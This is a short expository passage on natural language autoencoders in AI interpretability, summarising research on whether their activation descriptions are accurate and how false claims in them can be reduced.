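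Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the vector. The description could still be wrong about what the vector represents. An experiment in the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. The researchers started an autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, yet it rebuilt the vectors nearly as well as autoencoders with a normal start.

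The descriptions can still contain useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims in the descriptions by having another model reward true statements and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.
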